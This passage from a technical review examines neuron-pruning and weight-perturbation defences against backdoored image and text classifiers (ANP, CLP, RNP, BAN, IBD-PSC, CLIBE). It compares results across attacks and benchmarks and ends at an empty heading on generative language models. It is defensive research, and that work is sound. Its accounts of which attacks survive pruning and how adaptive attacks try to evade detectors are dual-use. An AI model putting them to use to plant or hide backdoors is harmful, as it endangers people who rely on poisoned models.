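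Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, make a general criticism of ANP that could explain the missing neurons. They argue that perturbing a few strong backdoor filters is enough to raise the loss, so ANP tends to overlook backdoor filters that contribute less. A stronger search may make this worse by relying more on the strong filters, while a single step from a random start may spread the perturbation over more filters. This explanation is a conjecture, since Li, Jiang and Yi were not analysing these figures. The step comparison also covers only one attack, and Wu and Wang do not report the variation between runs.

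Running the search for longer had a similar but smaller effect. On a BadNets network, 20 rounds of mask updates were enough to identify some backdoor neurons. Removing the 4 per cent of neurons with the lowest masks reduced the ASR to 6.28 per cent, with clean accuracy at 86.65 per cent. After 2,000 rounds, clean accuracy fell less, but Wu and Wang had to remove about 1 per cent more of the neurons than after shorter searches before the ASR fell. They suspect that some sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor receive low masks late in the search.

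### Other ways to find backdoor neurons

Several other methods rank neurons by different properties. If they select the same neurons as ANP, the link between sensitivity and the backdoor becomes more convincing.

The most direct measure is the trigger-activated change (TAC), which Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced for analysing backdoors. It compares a channel's output on an image with its output on the same image after adding the trigger. For channel k it is

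TAC(k) = average over x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(T(x))‖,

where x is a test image, T(x) is the image with the trigger, and F_k is the channel's map of activations. Calculating it requires the trigger, which a defender normally lacks. TAC also measures only how much a channel reacts to the trigger. It does not measure how much that reaction affects the network's answer.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested this second point by pruning. They found much higher TAC values in backdoored networks than in clean ones, especially in a few neurons, and then removed the neurons above a chosen threshold. For each of ten ordinary attacks, some threshold gave a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy, so these backdoors do depend on the neurons that react most to the trigger. The test is idealised because it uses the real trigger and the threshold can be chosen after seeing the results. The same pruning hurt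 accuracy on an attack that they designed to spread the backdoor over many neurons.

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs neither the trigger nor any data. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. A trigger is often a small change to the image, so a channel that reacts strongly to it should have a high Lipschitz constant. The exact value is hard to calculate, but for a channel with weights w_k in layer l it cannot exceed

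‖w_k‖ × s(W_1) × s(W_2) × … × s(W_{l−1}),

where s(W_i) is the largest factor by which layer i can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so it adds nothing to the product.

Channels in the same layer share the same factors from earlier layers, so they can be compared using only their own weights combined with the scale from batch normalisation. Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) removes any channel whose resulting value is far above its layer's average (three standard deviations above in the CIFAR-10 experiments). Across seven attacks, Zheng and colleagues reduced the average ASR from 98.72 to 2.81 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by 0.67 points. As they lowered the threshold, the ASR usually dropped sharply well before accuracy began to fall.

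CLP uses a Lipschitz bound on how strongly a channel can react to a change in the image, whereas ANP measures how strongly the network's output reacts to a change in the channel. A channel can score highly on one and not the other. A large batch-normalisation scale may raise both scores, though, because it amplifies the channel's reaction to the input and makes a given percentage change to the scale larger in absolute terms.

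Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) is closer to ANP. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) first train all the network's weights to misclassify 500 clean images, stopping when accuracy falls to chance. They then freeze those weights and learn a mask for each filter that restores as much accuracy as possible. Filters with low mask values are suspected of carrying the backdoor, and RNP removes them from the original network.

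The damaged network tended to assign every clean image to the backdoor's target class, which supports the 2021 finding. As in the 2021 work, the search used neither the trigger nor the target class, but this time it could change each weight freely.

Li and colleagues believe that the masks expose backdoor filters because the network reuses them to replace lost clean features. A simpler explanation is that these filters make the network assign clean images to the target class, so turning them down reduces the loss. Either way, the network must be damaged first. When Li and colleagues learned the masks on an undamaged BadNets network, the ASR stayed at 100 per cent, much as ANP's threshold removed nothing when there was no perturbation.

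Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning uses the size of a filter's weights to find backdoor neurons. Standard training shrinks weights that are not useful, so a filter with large weights is usually important to the network. Li, Jiang and Yi found that most backdoor filters have larger weights than clean filters that contribute equally to clean accuracy. Their method weakens the clean behaviour, then identifies large filters that the network does not need, while protecting those that matter most for clean images. It removed 30 neurons from each network and cut the average ASR across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 to 4.03 per cent.

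### Do the methods find the same neurons?

The methods may have removed different neurons even though they produced similar drops in ASR. A backdoor may depend on a chain of neurons across several layers, and removing neurons at different points in the chain could reduce ASR by similar amounts.

Zheng and colleagues provided the first evidence that the Lipschitz bound agrees with TAC. In their plots of each layer of a BadNets network, most channels with an exceptionally high TAC also had an unusually high bound. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient, and the plots cover one attack on one network.

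*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) makes a more direct comparison by measuring what share of the top neurons in the TAC ranking each method also selects. It compares fine-pruning's activations, CLP's bound, the masks from ANP and RNP, and a new measure, which is how much a neuron's weights change when the network unlearns clean images. The new measure had the highest overlap at every proportion of neurons tested, so it matches TAC more closely than ANP's masks do.

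Agreement between two rankings is most informative among the top few neurons, where less of it would occur by chance. Two unrelated rankings would share about 5 per cent of their choices if each selected 5 per cent of the neurons, but about half if each selected 50 per cent.

By that standard, agreement also depends on the dataset. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports that RNP's top-ranked neurons overlapped well with TAC's on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, but overlapped little on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The paper's own method, which tries to reconstruct the trigger-activated changes without the trigger, did well on all three.

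In both papers, the proposed method matched TAC best. TAC is also an imperfect reference, since a channel can react to the trigger without influencing the answer. A low overlap with TAC could mean that a method missed backdoor neurons, or that it left out neurons that only react to the trigger. Neither comparison directly measures the overlap between ANP and CLP, so each may remove some backdoor neurons that the other leaves in place.

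### Are all the sensitive neurons backdoor neurons?

A successful pruning experiment shows that the removed neurons matter to the backdoor as a group, but not that each one matters. The number removed is also a poor measure of the backdoor's size, because it depends on the method and threshold.

The number of neurons removed for the same attack varies widely. On a BadNets network, Li and colleagues needed to remove 41 neurons with RNP to bring the ASR down to 0.20 per cent. ANP removed 94 and left it at 0.53 per cent, with slightly lower clean accuracy. In their Blend experiment, ANP removed 42 neurons for an ASR of 0.50 per cent, while Wu and Wang removed 233 for almost the same result. The two Blend experiments used different amounts of poisoned training data and different pruning thresholds, so the gap doesn't show exactly how many of the 233 removals were unnecessary, but it would be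 a mistake to describe all 233 as backdoor neurons.

RNP's results at different thresholds show more closely where the backdoor breaks down in the BadNets network:

| Neurons removed by RNP | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 93.40 |
| 11 | 95.50 | 92.84 |
| 23 | 81.00 | 92.80 |
| 41 | 0.20 | 92.22 |
| 75 | 0 | 91.17 |
| 178 | 0 | 86.92 |

Most of the fall came between 23 and 41 pruned neurons. After that, almost no backdoor was left to remove, and further pruning mainly reduced clean accuracy.

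Some neurons also serve both the backdoor and ordinary classification. Li, Jiang and Yi removed filters one at a time and measured how much the loss rose on clean images and on triggered ones. Removing many of the filters raised mainly one of the two losses, but removing some, which they call hybrid, raised both, and removing others had little effect on either. Pruning a hybrid filter weakens the backdoor and damages ordinary classification, so no threshold for pruning whole filters can completely separate the two effects.

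Even tests on single filters cannot determine each filter's role. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) makes the same measurements and points out that the effect of removing several filters is not the sum of their individual effects. For example, if two filters detect the trigger and either can activate the backdoor, removing one would leave the ASR almost unchanged. Testing filters one at a time would class both as unimportant, although removing them together would disable the backdoor.

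## Comparisons across attacks and network designs

Most of the evidence that backdoor neurons are sensitive comes from a few attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Xu and Koffas tested ANP against a wider range of twelve attacks. It nearly eliminated eight of the backdoors and left four partly working. In all four cases, the attacker needs to alter only the training data.

### Twelve attacks against one defence

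Xu and Koffas used only ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Their poisoning attacks altered 5 per cent of the training set, and they ran ANP with its published default settings and 500 clean images. The attacks they tested include two supply-chain attacks, DFST and DFBA. In DFST, the attacker controls the training and uses that control to stop the network from relying on simple features of the trigger. DFBA, mentioned earlier but not by name, writes its backdoor directly into one neuron per layer, without any training.

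| Attack | Attacker controls | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after ANP (%) | ASR before (%) | ASR after ANP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | data | 94.42 | 93.57 | 100 | 0.33 |
| WaNet | training | 93.60 | 91.08 | 99.37 | 0.49 |
| SSDT | training | 93.70 | 93.88 | 90.30 | 0.60 |
| Input-aware | training | 92.88 | 92.84 | 97.10 | 0.71 |
| BadNets | data | 93.13 | 91.60 | 100 | 1.06 |
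| Bpp | training | 94.19 | 92.96 | 99.93 | 2.97 |
| DFST | training | 95.23 | 94.64 | 100 | 3.72 |
| DFBA | weights | 88.99 | 88.96 | 100 | 9.55 |
| Label-consistent | data | 94.31 | 91.02 | 100 | 24.43 |
| AdvDoor | data | 93.97 | 91.46 | 100 | 28.83 |
| Narcissus | data | 93.58 | 89.76 | 99.64 | 49.18 |
| Adap-Blend | data | 92.74 | 86.48 | 99.67 | 67.73 |

Xu and Koffas count an attack as resisting a defence if its ASR stays above 60 per cent, and by that standard only Adap-Blend resisted ANP. The standard is generous to the defence, since Narcissus still worked on about half of the triggered images after ANP.

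Attacks that require control of the training or the weights did worse than those that only poison data, even though they give the attacker more control. All six ended with an ASR below 10 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Their designers had used the extra control to make triggers harder to see, or to make triggered images look like clean ones in the network's internal features. Neither aim requires spreading the backdoor over many neurons. DFBA is the extreme case. Its backdoor is a short chain of neurons, and disabling them reduced clean accuracy by 0.03 points.

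The accuracy figures also help explain why ANP failed in the other four networks. It reduced their clean accuracy by 4.0 points on average, compared with 0.8 points for the other eight. So ANP did remove sensitive neurons from the four networks, including some that were useful for ordinary classification, but the neurons it kept still held enough of the backdoor for the attack to work.

### Why four backdoors partly survived

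AdvDoor and Narcissus both use triggers made from features of the target class. A network that recognises birds already has neurons that respond to bird-like features, and a trigger made from such features can use those neurons instead of requiring new ones. ANP would tend to keep these neurons, because removing them would make the network worse at recognising real birds. Hybrid filters pose the same problem, but the attacker's choice of trigger makes it worse here.

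Another possible reason for the high ASR is that AdvDoor's trigger, an adversarial perturbation, might push images towards the target class even in a network with no backdoor. If so, part of the remaining 28.83 per cent would have nothing to do with backdoor neurons. But a different defence, FT-SAM, reduced AdvDoor's ASR to 1.23 per cent while keeping clean accuracy at 92.18 per cent, so the perturbation has little effect on at least one repaired network. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network while favouring flat regions of the loss. This training may also make a network more resistant to adversarial perturbations, so the result does not fully rule out this explanation.

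Adap-Blend, by contrast, keeps the correct labels on some of its poisoned images, which makes the network less likely to predict the target class at any sign of the trigger. The training images also contain varied fragments of the trigger, while the attacker uses a stronger version at test time. The network may therefore learn many weak responses that add up when the whole trigger appears. If so, the attack would still work after some of them were removed.

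The label-consistent attack fits neither account well, because its trigger is an ordinary patch. Its results also differ the most between studies. Wu and Wang reduced its ASR to 3.98 per cent with the same defence, network design, dataset and number of clean images as Xu and Koffas. However, Wu and Wang put the trigger on 80 per cent of the target class, while Xu and Koffas poisoned 5 per cent of the whole training set, which is at most half of that class. The networks also had different training schedules. Xu and Koffas give no measure of variation between runs, so chance may explain some of the gap.

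Other defences had very different results on the same four backdoors. The table shows the ASR that each one left.

| Attack | ANP | Fine-pruning | CLP | RNP | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 24.43 | 93.57 | 0.38 | 33.60 | 1.91 |
| AdvDoor | 28.83 | 98.69 | 6.13 | 44.60 | 1.23 |
| Narcissus | 49.18 | 96.54 | 97.82 | 94.59 | 23.98 |
| Adap-Blend | 67.73 | 95.50 | 99.62 | 1.56 | 22.40 |

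CLP removed the label-consistent backdoor by pruning alone and left clean accuracy at 90.96 per cent, so that backdoor must have depended on a limited set of neurons, some of which ANP missed. RNP's success against Adap-Blend is less informative because clean accuracy fell to 78.63 per cent. Against Narcissus, ANP did much better than the other three pruning methods, but it still did not do well.

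These results show why the ASR after pruning is only an indirect measure of sensitivity. A backdoor can survive because its neurons are insensitive, but also because other neurons are more sensitive, because ANP's objective protects neurons with two roles, or because the settings are wrong. In Wu and Wang's own Blend network, for example, the one-step search removed the backdoor at a budget of 0.4 but not at 0.1. A direct test would perturb the weights of each network and count how many clean images move to the target class. Wu and Wang's perturbation experiment did this for only two of the twelve attacks, BadNets and the input-aware attack.

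### Do subtle triggers need more prominent neurons?

Xu and Koffas conjecture that a trigger that barely changes the image needs more influential internal features to work, and that this makes the backdoor easier to find. They are referring to WaNet, Bpp and the input-aware attack. After pruning, the average ASR across ANP, fine-pruning, CLP and RNP was between 0.77 and 7.39 per cent for each of these three attacks, compared with 33.90 per cent for BadNets and 39.71 per cent for Blend, whose triggers are easier to see.

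The ANP results do not show this difference. BadNets and Blend ended at 1.06 and 0.33 per cent, about as low as the three attacks classed as subtle, so the gap in the averages comes from the other defences. AdvDoor and Narcissus are also hard to reconcile with the conjecture. Their triggers change no pixel by more than 8 and 16 levels out of 255 respectively, yet they were among the hardest to remove. The input-aware trigger may not be subtle either. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the image quality of poisoned and clean pictures and found that this trigger is often highly visible, because the attack does not limit its size.

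A better explanation may be how far the trigger overlaps with the features the network already uses to recognise clean images. A slight warp or a reduced number of colours is not characteristic of planes or birds, so the network needs separate features to detect it. One of Xu and Koffas's measurements fits this. For each network, they learned a mask that divides the features before the final layer into a part that classifies clean images correctly and a part that misclassifies them. The second part produced a much higher loss in the WaNet, Bpp and input-aware networks, and was less prominent in the AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend networks. This is suggestive but does not test the cause, because it compares different attacks and does not vary the overlap within one attack.

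The number of target classes might matter too. Wang, Tian and colleagues report that attacks with several target classes withstand state-of-the-art defences, although these attacks have been studied less than all-to-one attacks. ANP did remove the input-aware all-to-all backdoor in the 2021 experiments, so having several targets does not always defeat it.

### Results at different poisoning rates

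*BackdoorBench* is a collection of attacks and defences with a common procedure for testing them. Wu and colleagues used it to run twelve attacks against sixteen defences, with 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the training data poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, ANP performed relatively well at all five rates, except against a few attacks. Xu and Koffas found broadly the same at 5 per cent.

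More poisoning did not always make the backdoor harder to remove, and for some attacks the ASR after ANP was highest at a middle poisoning rate. At very low rates an attack may barely work, while at high rates the backdoor is more pronounced and, according to Wu and colleagues, its neurons are easier to identify. In their example, the SIG attack, ANP removed 328 neurons at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent and 466 at 10 per cent. Afterwards, the triggered images still formed a separate cluster in the network's internal features at 5 per cent, but were scattered at 10 per cent.

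CLP showed the opposite trend, with the ASR after pruning usually rising with the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning involves more neurons in the backdoor, which makes it harder to remove without losing accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation for ANP, since the extra neurons would be present for both defences. The two methods' thresholds might explain the difference. CLP removes channels that stand out from the average of their layer, and channels stand out less when many are affected. ANP compares each mask with a fixed value, so it can remove any number of neurons.

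A data-poisoning attacker might therefore survive ANP better by using a lower poisoning rate. A rate of 5 per cent is also high for some attacks, and Narcissus was designed to need 0.05 per cent or less. The comparison of twelve attacks may thus understate how well some of them would survive at the rates an attacker would choose.

### Why the benchmarks are hard to compare

The two sets of results cannot be compared number by number, partly because the researchers chose ANP's pruning threshold differently. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) audited *BackdoorBench* in *TARE* and found that it sets the threshold using the ASR on test images, which a real defender could not measure without the trigger. Xu and Koffas used ANP's default settings, so a backdoor that partly survived in their experiment might disappear under the benchmark's more favourable rule.

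The choice matters because Wu and colleagues found that ANP's pruning settings strongly affect both ASR and clean accuracy, even against BadNets and Blend. This appears to contradict Wu and Wang, who describe ANP as insensitive to its settings. Part of the conflict arises because Wu and Wang mainly varied the perturbation budget and the balance between the two losses.

The audit also applied ANP to control networks, which were trained in the same way as the BadNets networks but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. ANP reduced their clean accuracy by 2.49 points with the benchmark's rule, and by 6.44 points with a rule that never uses the ASR. ANP can therefore remove useful neurons from a network that has no working backdoor, so a loss of accuracy after ANP does not by itself show that a backdoor shares neurons with ordinary classification. This weakens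 any inference from the accuracy losses in the comparison of twelve attacks.

Differences between the backdoored networks also complicate comparisons. For WaNet, Bpp and the input-aware attack, *BackdoorBench* schedules the first drop in learning rate for epoch 100, when training ends. The rate therefore never falls, and the networks finish with lower accuracy than they could reach. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule for their WaNet controls, average clean accuracy rose from 91.50 to 94.18 per cent.

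This shows in the published figures. The WaNet network in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, which follows the benchmark's default configuration, had a clean accuracy of 91.25 per cent and an ASR of 89.73 per cent before any defence. Xu and Koffas used half the poisoning rate but started from a clean accuracy of 93.60 per cent and an ASR of 99.37 per cent. The audit measured accuracy and not sensitivity, so it is still unknown whether the unfinished training also changes how sensitive the neurons are.

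### Convolutional networks and fully connected layers

Wu and Wang tested ANP on BadNets backdoors in four convolutional designs: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2. ANP could remove the backdoor from all four, but on MobileNet-V2 the search for masks failed to converge at the standard perturbation budget of 0.4, so they halved the budget to 0.2. This may be because MobileNet-V2, a small network built for phones, has less spare capacity, so that a 40 per cent change to its neurons disrupts ordinary classification too much for the search to find a good solution.

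The right proportion of neurons to remove also differed between networks. ResNet-18 kept a high ASR until about 5 per cent of its neurons were removed, whereas MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of clean accuracy beyond 5 per cent. A threshold on the mask values transferred better, since any threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 gave a low ASR and high clean accuracy in all four networks. The result supports the finding across convolutional designs, but only for one of the easiest backdoors to remove. It does not show whether Narcissus or Adap-Blend would be harder or easier to remove from a ResNet-50.

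The type of layer makes a clearer difference. In the small digit-recognition network, the backdoor was much easier to remove from the convolutional layers than from the fully connected layer. When Wu and Wang used ANP to prune the whole network, it removed eight of 560 neurons. The ASR was then 0.32 per cent and clean accuracy was 99.22 per cent. In a second network with only fully connected layers, ANP had to remove 560 of 2,000 neurons. The ASR fell from 100 to 1.93 per cent, but clean accuracy also fell, from 98.08 to 93.86 per cent.

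A convolutional filter processes one small patch of the image at a time, so it can specialise in the trigger's pattern. A neuron in the first fully connected layer receives the whole image and may combine the trigger with parts of the digit. This would explain why the backdoor was harder to separate there, though two small networks and one simple trigger are weak evidence for a general rule.

Wu and colleagues looked for specialised neurons in larger networks without using ANP. They showed each network equal numbers of clean and triggered images and found the images that activated each neuron most. For each layer, they then recorded the highest share of triggered images among any neuron's top images. This share was fairly stable across attacks and datasets in PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-tiny, a more recent convolutional design. In VGG-19 it varied widely and was sometimes very low even in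 the last layers. The attacks also tended to be weaker where the share was low, so the backdoors may have failed in these cases rather than worked without specialised neurons.

### Larger datasets and transformers

Results on small images may not carry over to larger datasets. In an earlier version of *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues found that ANP worked well on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB but much less well on Tiny ImageNet. They scored defences with

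(fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

where both falls are fractions and a negative fall counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. A lower score could therefore mean that the backdoor survived or that accuracy suffered, and these have different implications for sensitivity. Most of the other defences also scored lower on Tiny ImageNet, so the problem is not peculiar to ANP.

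Xu and Koffas tested eight of their twelve attacks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with full-sized photographs and a newer convolutional network called InceptionNeXt. They left out ANP but included CLP, which also depends on a few neurons standing out. On CIFAR-10, CLP had reduced WaNet to 2.12 per cent and the input-aware attack to 0.74 per cent, but on the ImageNet subset it left them at 99.78 and 84.49 per cent. The backdoors could still be removed, since FT-SAM reduced both to below 1 per cent. Because the dataset and the network changed together, it is impossible to tell which of them made CLP fail. But how easily pruning removes WaNet from a small ResNet clearly does not depend on the attack alone.

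Vision transformers are harder still to assess. *BackdoorBench* includes one, ViT-B/16, but its version of ANP relies on batch normalisation, which standard vision transformers do not use. Their layer normalisation also has a learned scale and shift, so a similar perturbation is possible in principle, but it might not single out backdoor neurons in the same way. Xu and Koffas tested five large networks, four of them transformers, but only with fine-tuning defences and only against Grond, an attack they designed to evade parameter-space defences. Neither study therefore shows whether an ordinary backdoor makes a vision transformer's neurons unusually sensitive. The closest evidence comes from text classifiers, where perturbing attention weights activated backdoors, but those perturbations were chosen to produce a particular class rather than any error.

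## Detection trials: telling backdoored models from clean ones

ANP can damage a network that has no working backdoor, so a defender would like to know whether a network has one before pruning. Perturbation can detect backdoors only if clean networks are clearly less sensitive to it than backdoored ones, whatever their design and training data.

### How BAN works

*BAN* turns the 2021 perturbation search into a detector of the same name. The detector requires a set of clean images about 1 per cent the size of the training set, and works in four steps:

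1. Find an adversarial neuron perturbation that raises the loss on the clean images. On CIFAR-10, the search takes 30 steps with a perturbation budget of 0.3.
2. Return to the original weights and learn a mask that separates the features that give the right answer from the rest. The features are the numbers that the final layer receives, 8,192 of them in this version of ResNet-18.
3. Put the perturbation back, run the clean images through the network, and pass only the features outside the mask to the final layer.
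4. Flag the network if the predictions gather in one class.

The mask m gives each feature a value between 0 and 1. If g(x) stands for the features and f for the final layer, the search minimises

L(f(g(x) ⊙ m), y) − L(f(g(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y) + λ|m|,

where y is the correct label and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The first term favours a mask that keeps the features needed for the right answer. The second favours leaving out features that lead to a wrong answer, as backdoor features should. The third keeps the mask small, since otherwise it fills with ones and leaves nothing outside. The choice of λ is delicate. In one CIFAR-10 example, the mask's values added up to 7,898 with λ at 0.7 and to only 597 with λ at 0.8. The trials used 0.75.

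BAN adds the mask because results varied widely between searches when the perturbation was used alone. That variation makes a single search an unreliable test, even if backdoored networks are more sensitive on average. BAN's detection rates are for the perturbation and the mask together, and the paper gives no rates for either alone.

Other measurements suggest that the relative importance of the perturbation and the mask depends on the attack. Before any perturbation, the features outside the mask gave a loss of only 0.26 in a BadNets network and 0.20 in a Blend network. These features still classified most images correctly, so most of the errors BAN relies on must come from the perturbation. In the WaNet, input-aware and Bpp networks, the loss was between 2.25 and 2.80. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives 2.30, so the features outside the mask were already useless for classifying clean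 images. BAN's success on BadNets and Blend is therefore better evidence of weight sensitivity than its success on the other three attacks.

### Results on 360 networks

The main trial used CIFAR-10 and three network designs, ResNet-18, VGG16 and DenseNet-121. Each design had 20 clean networks, plus 20 backdoored networks for each of the five attacks. BAN flagged 290 of the 300 backdoored networks and none of the 60 clean ones. Its lowest detection rate was 17 of 20, for Blend on VGG16.

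The other detectors in the trial try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse and Tabor search for a small patch that makes the network assign images to one class, while FeatureRE, Unicorn and BTI-DBF can also search for triggers that show up mainly in the network's internal features.

| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged (of 300) | Clean networks flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 290 | 0 |
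| BTI-DBF (modified) | 260 | 9 |
| Unicorn | 243 | 20 |
| FeatureRE | 211 | 10 |
| Neural Cleanse | 158 | 0 |
| Tabor | 153 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse and Tabor missed all 60 networks backdoored with the input-aware attack, probably because that attack uses a different trigger for each image. The comparison also depends on settings. With its default settings, Unicorn flagged every network, including the clean ones, so the researchers had to adjust the settings.

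On larger or different image datasets, BAN flagged all 120 backdoored ResNet-18 networks and none of the 20 clean ones. But the researchers lowered the perturbation budget to 0.2 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.1 for a 200-class subset of ImageNet. A defender with an unfamiliar kind of network would have to find a suitable budget, probably by testing networks known to be clean.

BAN flagged none of the 60 clean networks, but at 95 per cent confidence its true false-positive rate could still be almost 5 per cent. The trial also lacked a control for class imbalance like Wu and Wang's, so it is unclear whether uneven training data could make BAN flag a clean network.

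*BAN* gives no numerical cut-off for how concentrated the predictions must be in one class, but it does report counts for two small networks without convolutional layers. After perturbation and masking, the BadNets network assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class, and the clean network assigned 419. An even spread across classes would be 500 each. The counts cover only the target class, so the clean network's predictions might still have concentrated in another class, as they did in Wu and Wang's clean network.

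BAN also flagged 18 of 20 networks with a label-consistent backdoor. For all-to-all backdoors, the paper suggests examining each class separately, but it tests only removal, not detection.

To remove a backdoor, BAN fine-tunes the network to classify clean images correctly both with and without the perturbation. Across five ResNet-18 backdoors, this reduced average ASR from 99.32 to 2.21 per cent and average clean accuracy from 93.80 to 92.43 per cent.

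### BAN's adaptive test

*BAN* reports that the detector also resists two attacks that the paper calls adaptive, one of which is SSDT. Both disguise the internal features of triggered images, which challenges detectors that compare features but doesn't directly test one based on weight perturbation. Unlike Grond, these attacks were not designed against parameter-space defences. A harder test was possible, because the paper assumes an attacker with full control of the training, who could have trained the network to react less to perturbation.

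The identity of the second attack is also unclear, because the text describes Adap-Blend but the results tables list Adap-Patch, a related attack by the same researchers. The difference matters because Adap-Blend survived ANP better than any of the other eleven attacks in the comparison.

### Why triggered images stay stable

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, found that when they changed the weights of a backdoored network, its answers on triggered images were unusually stable. This seems at first to contradict the 2021 finding. They used this stability to check individual images for triggers, rather than whole networks for backdoors.

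In one experiment, researchers multiplied the learned scale and shift parameters in a ResNet-18's batch normalisation layers by 1.5, starting with the last layer and gradually including earlier ones. In a clean network, confidence in its original prediction fell at almost the same rate for images with and without a trigger. In networks backdoored with BadNets, WaNet or a third attack, confidence fell for clean images but hardly changed for triggered ones.

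The two findings are compatible, because a push towards the target class affects clean and triggered images differently. If a perturbation adds 3 points to a network's score for "plane", a clean cat image that scored 2 points higher for "cat" than for "plane" is now classified as a plane. A cat image with the trigger was already classified as a plane, so its classification stays the same. Clean inputs to a backdoored network can therefore be fragile while triggered inputs are stable. But confidence on clean images fell in the clean network too, so this experiment does not test whether backdoored networks are more sensitive than clean ones.

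Hou and colleagues also prove a theorem about scaling a single layer, assuming that the layer's features follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Scaling up its batch normalisation can then make the features arbitrarily large, and beyond a certain size the backdoored network assigns even clean images to the target class. This supports the 2021 finding, but a single layer can require an unreasonably large factor, so in practice they scale several layers by 1.5.

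The detector first finds how many layers it must scale before the network misclassifies more than 60 per cent of 100 clean images. It then makes five copies of the network, scaling that many layers in the first and one more in each subsequent copy. It flags an image if the copies' average confidence in the unscaled network's prediction is above 0.9. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen triggered image scored higher than a clean one about 99 per cent of the time.

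The detector's false positives show that the theorem does not fully explain these results. If scaling pushed every image towards the target class, the network's predictions for clean images of that class should stay the same, and the detector should wrongly flag them. In a WaNet network it flagged 69.20 per cent of them, compared with 8.16 per cent of clean images from other classes. But in a BadNets network it flagged only 0.20 per cent of clean target-class images and 1.88 per cent of the others. Something besides a general push towards the target class must keep the BadNets network's predictions for triggered images stable, perhaps the backdoor neurons' strong response to the trigger.

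Hou and colleagues also tested an attack on the effect itself by training backdoored networks to classify clean images correctly after scaling. The detector still ranked triggered images above clean ones at least 97.9 per cent of the time for BadNets and for a backdoor with a physical-style trigger. For WaNet, the figure fell to 81.9 per cent at worst, oddly in the setting that gave the new training objective the least weight. They attribute the detector's resistance to how it chooses layers for each network, because the chosen layers usually differ from those scaled during the attacker's training. Training against many different choices of layers would be a stronger attack.

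### Text classifiers

Zeng and colleagues turned their targeted perturbation of attention weights into a detector called CLIBE. It fits each perturbation to at most 80 texts from one class, then measures the margin on other texts from that class. The margin is the gap between the score for the suspected target class and the highest other score.

If the perturbation has activated a backdoor, the margins should be similar from text to text. CLIBE measures their spread by their entropy,

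−Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the share of margins in the i-th interval of width 0.5. It repeats the process for each pair of classes and flags the model if the lowest entropy is below 2.0. In one example, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored toxicity classifier and 2.89 for a clean one.

The main trial used BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used Transformer models, fine-tuned on four datasets. The triggers were machine-written continuations, writing styles such as poetry, and a particular sentence structure. CLIBE flagged 900 of 960 backdoored models and 3.4 per cent of clean ones. Its detection rate was at least 75 per cent for every combination of trigger, dataset and model. The false-positive rate may be based on fewer clean models than the paper suggests, because the rates are identical for all three triggers even though each was supposed to have its own set of clean models.

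These results required only small weight changes, with limits that allowed a typical relative change of about 7 per cent per weight in BERT and 4 per cent in RoBERTa. When Zeng and colleagues ran the detector without the perturbation, its detection rate on a dataset of news articles fell from between 80 and 100 per cent to between 2.5 and 37.5 per cent. This is clearer evidence than BAN's results that the perturbation itself exposes the backdoor.

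CLIBE was less reliable when a backdoor worked only on texts from one class. It found 95.8 per cent of these backdoors when the trigger was style, 75 per cent when it was a machine-written continuation, and only 58.3 per cent when it was sentence structure.

Zeng and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks. One made the model's confidence vary between triggered texts to increase the entropy. CLIBE still found more than 90 per cent of these backdoors for two of the triggers, and more than 70 per cent on average when the trigger was sentence structure.

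The other two attacks targeted the weight perturbation. In one, the attacker knew which layer CLIBE would perturb and kept that layer's weights, and sometimes those of later layers, at their original clean values. CLIBE detected 97 per cent of these models. In the other, the attacker put the backdoor in earlier layers and then trained the later ones on clean data. CLIBE detected all 20 of these models. Both attacks move the backdoor away from the layer under test, but neither trains the model to resist the perturbation.

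### False positives among public models

Zeng and colleagues used CLIBE to scan 49 popular models from Hugging Face, and it flagged three. One, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in the previous month, had an entropy of 1.1. It misclassified 96 per cent of test texts with machine-written continuations, so the researchers suspect a backdoor. The other two had entropies of about 1.9, just below the threshold, and made few errors on any of the three kinds of trigger. These two may well be false positives, since one or two would be expected among 49 clean models at a false-positive rate of 3.4 per cent.

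False positives are a bigger problem when backdoors are rare. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, a detector with CLIBE's average rates would flag about nine backdoored models and 34 clean ones in every 1,000, so nearly four out of five flagged models would be clean.

### Generative language models

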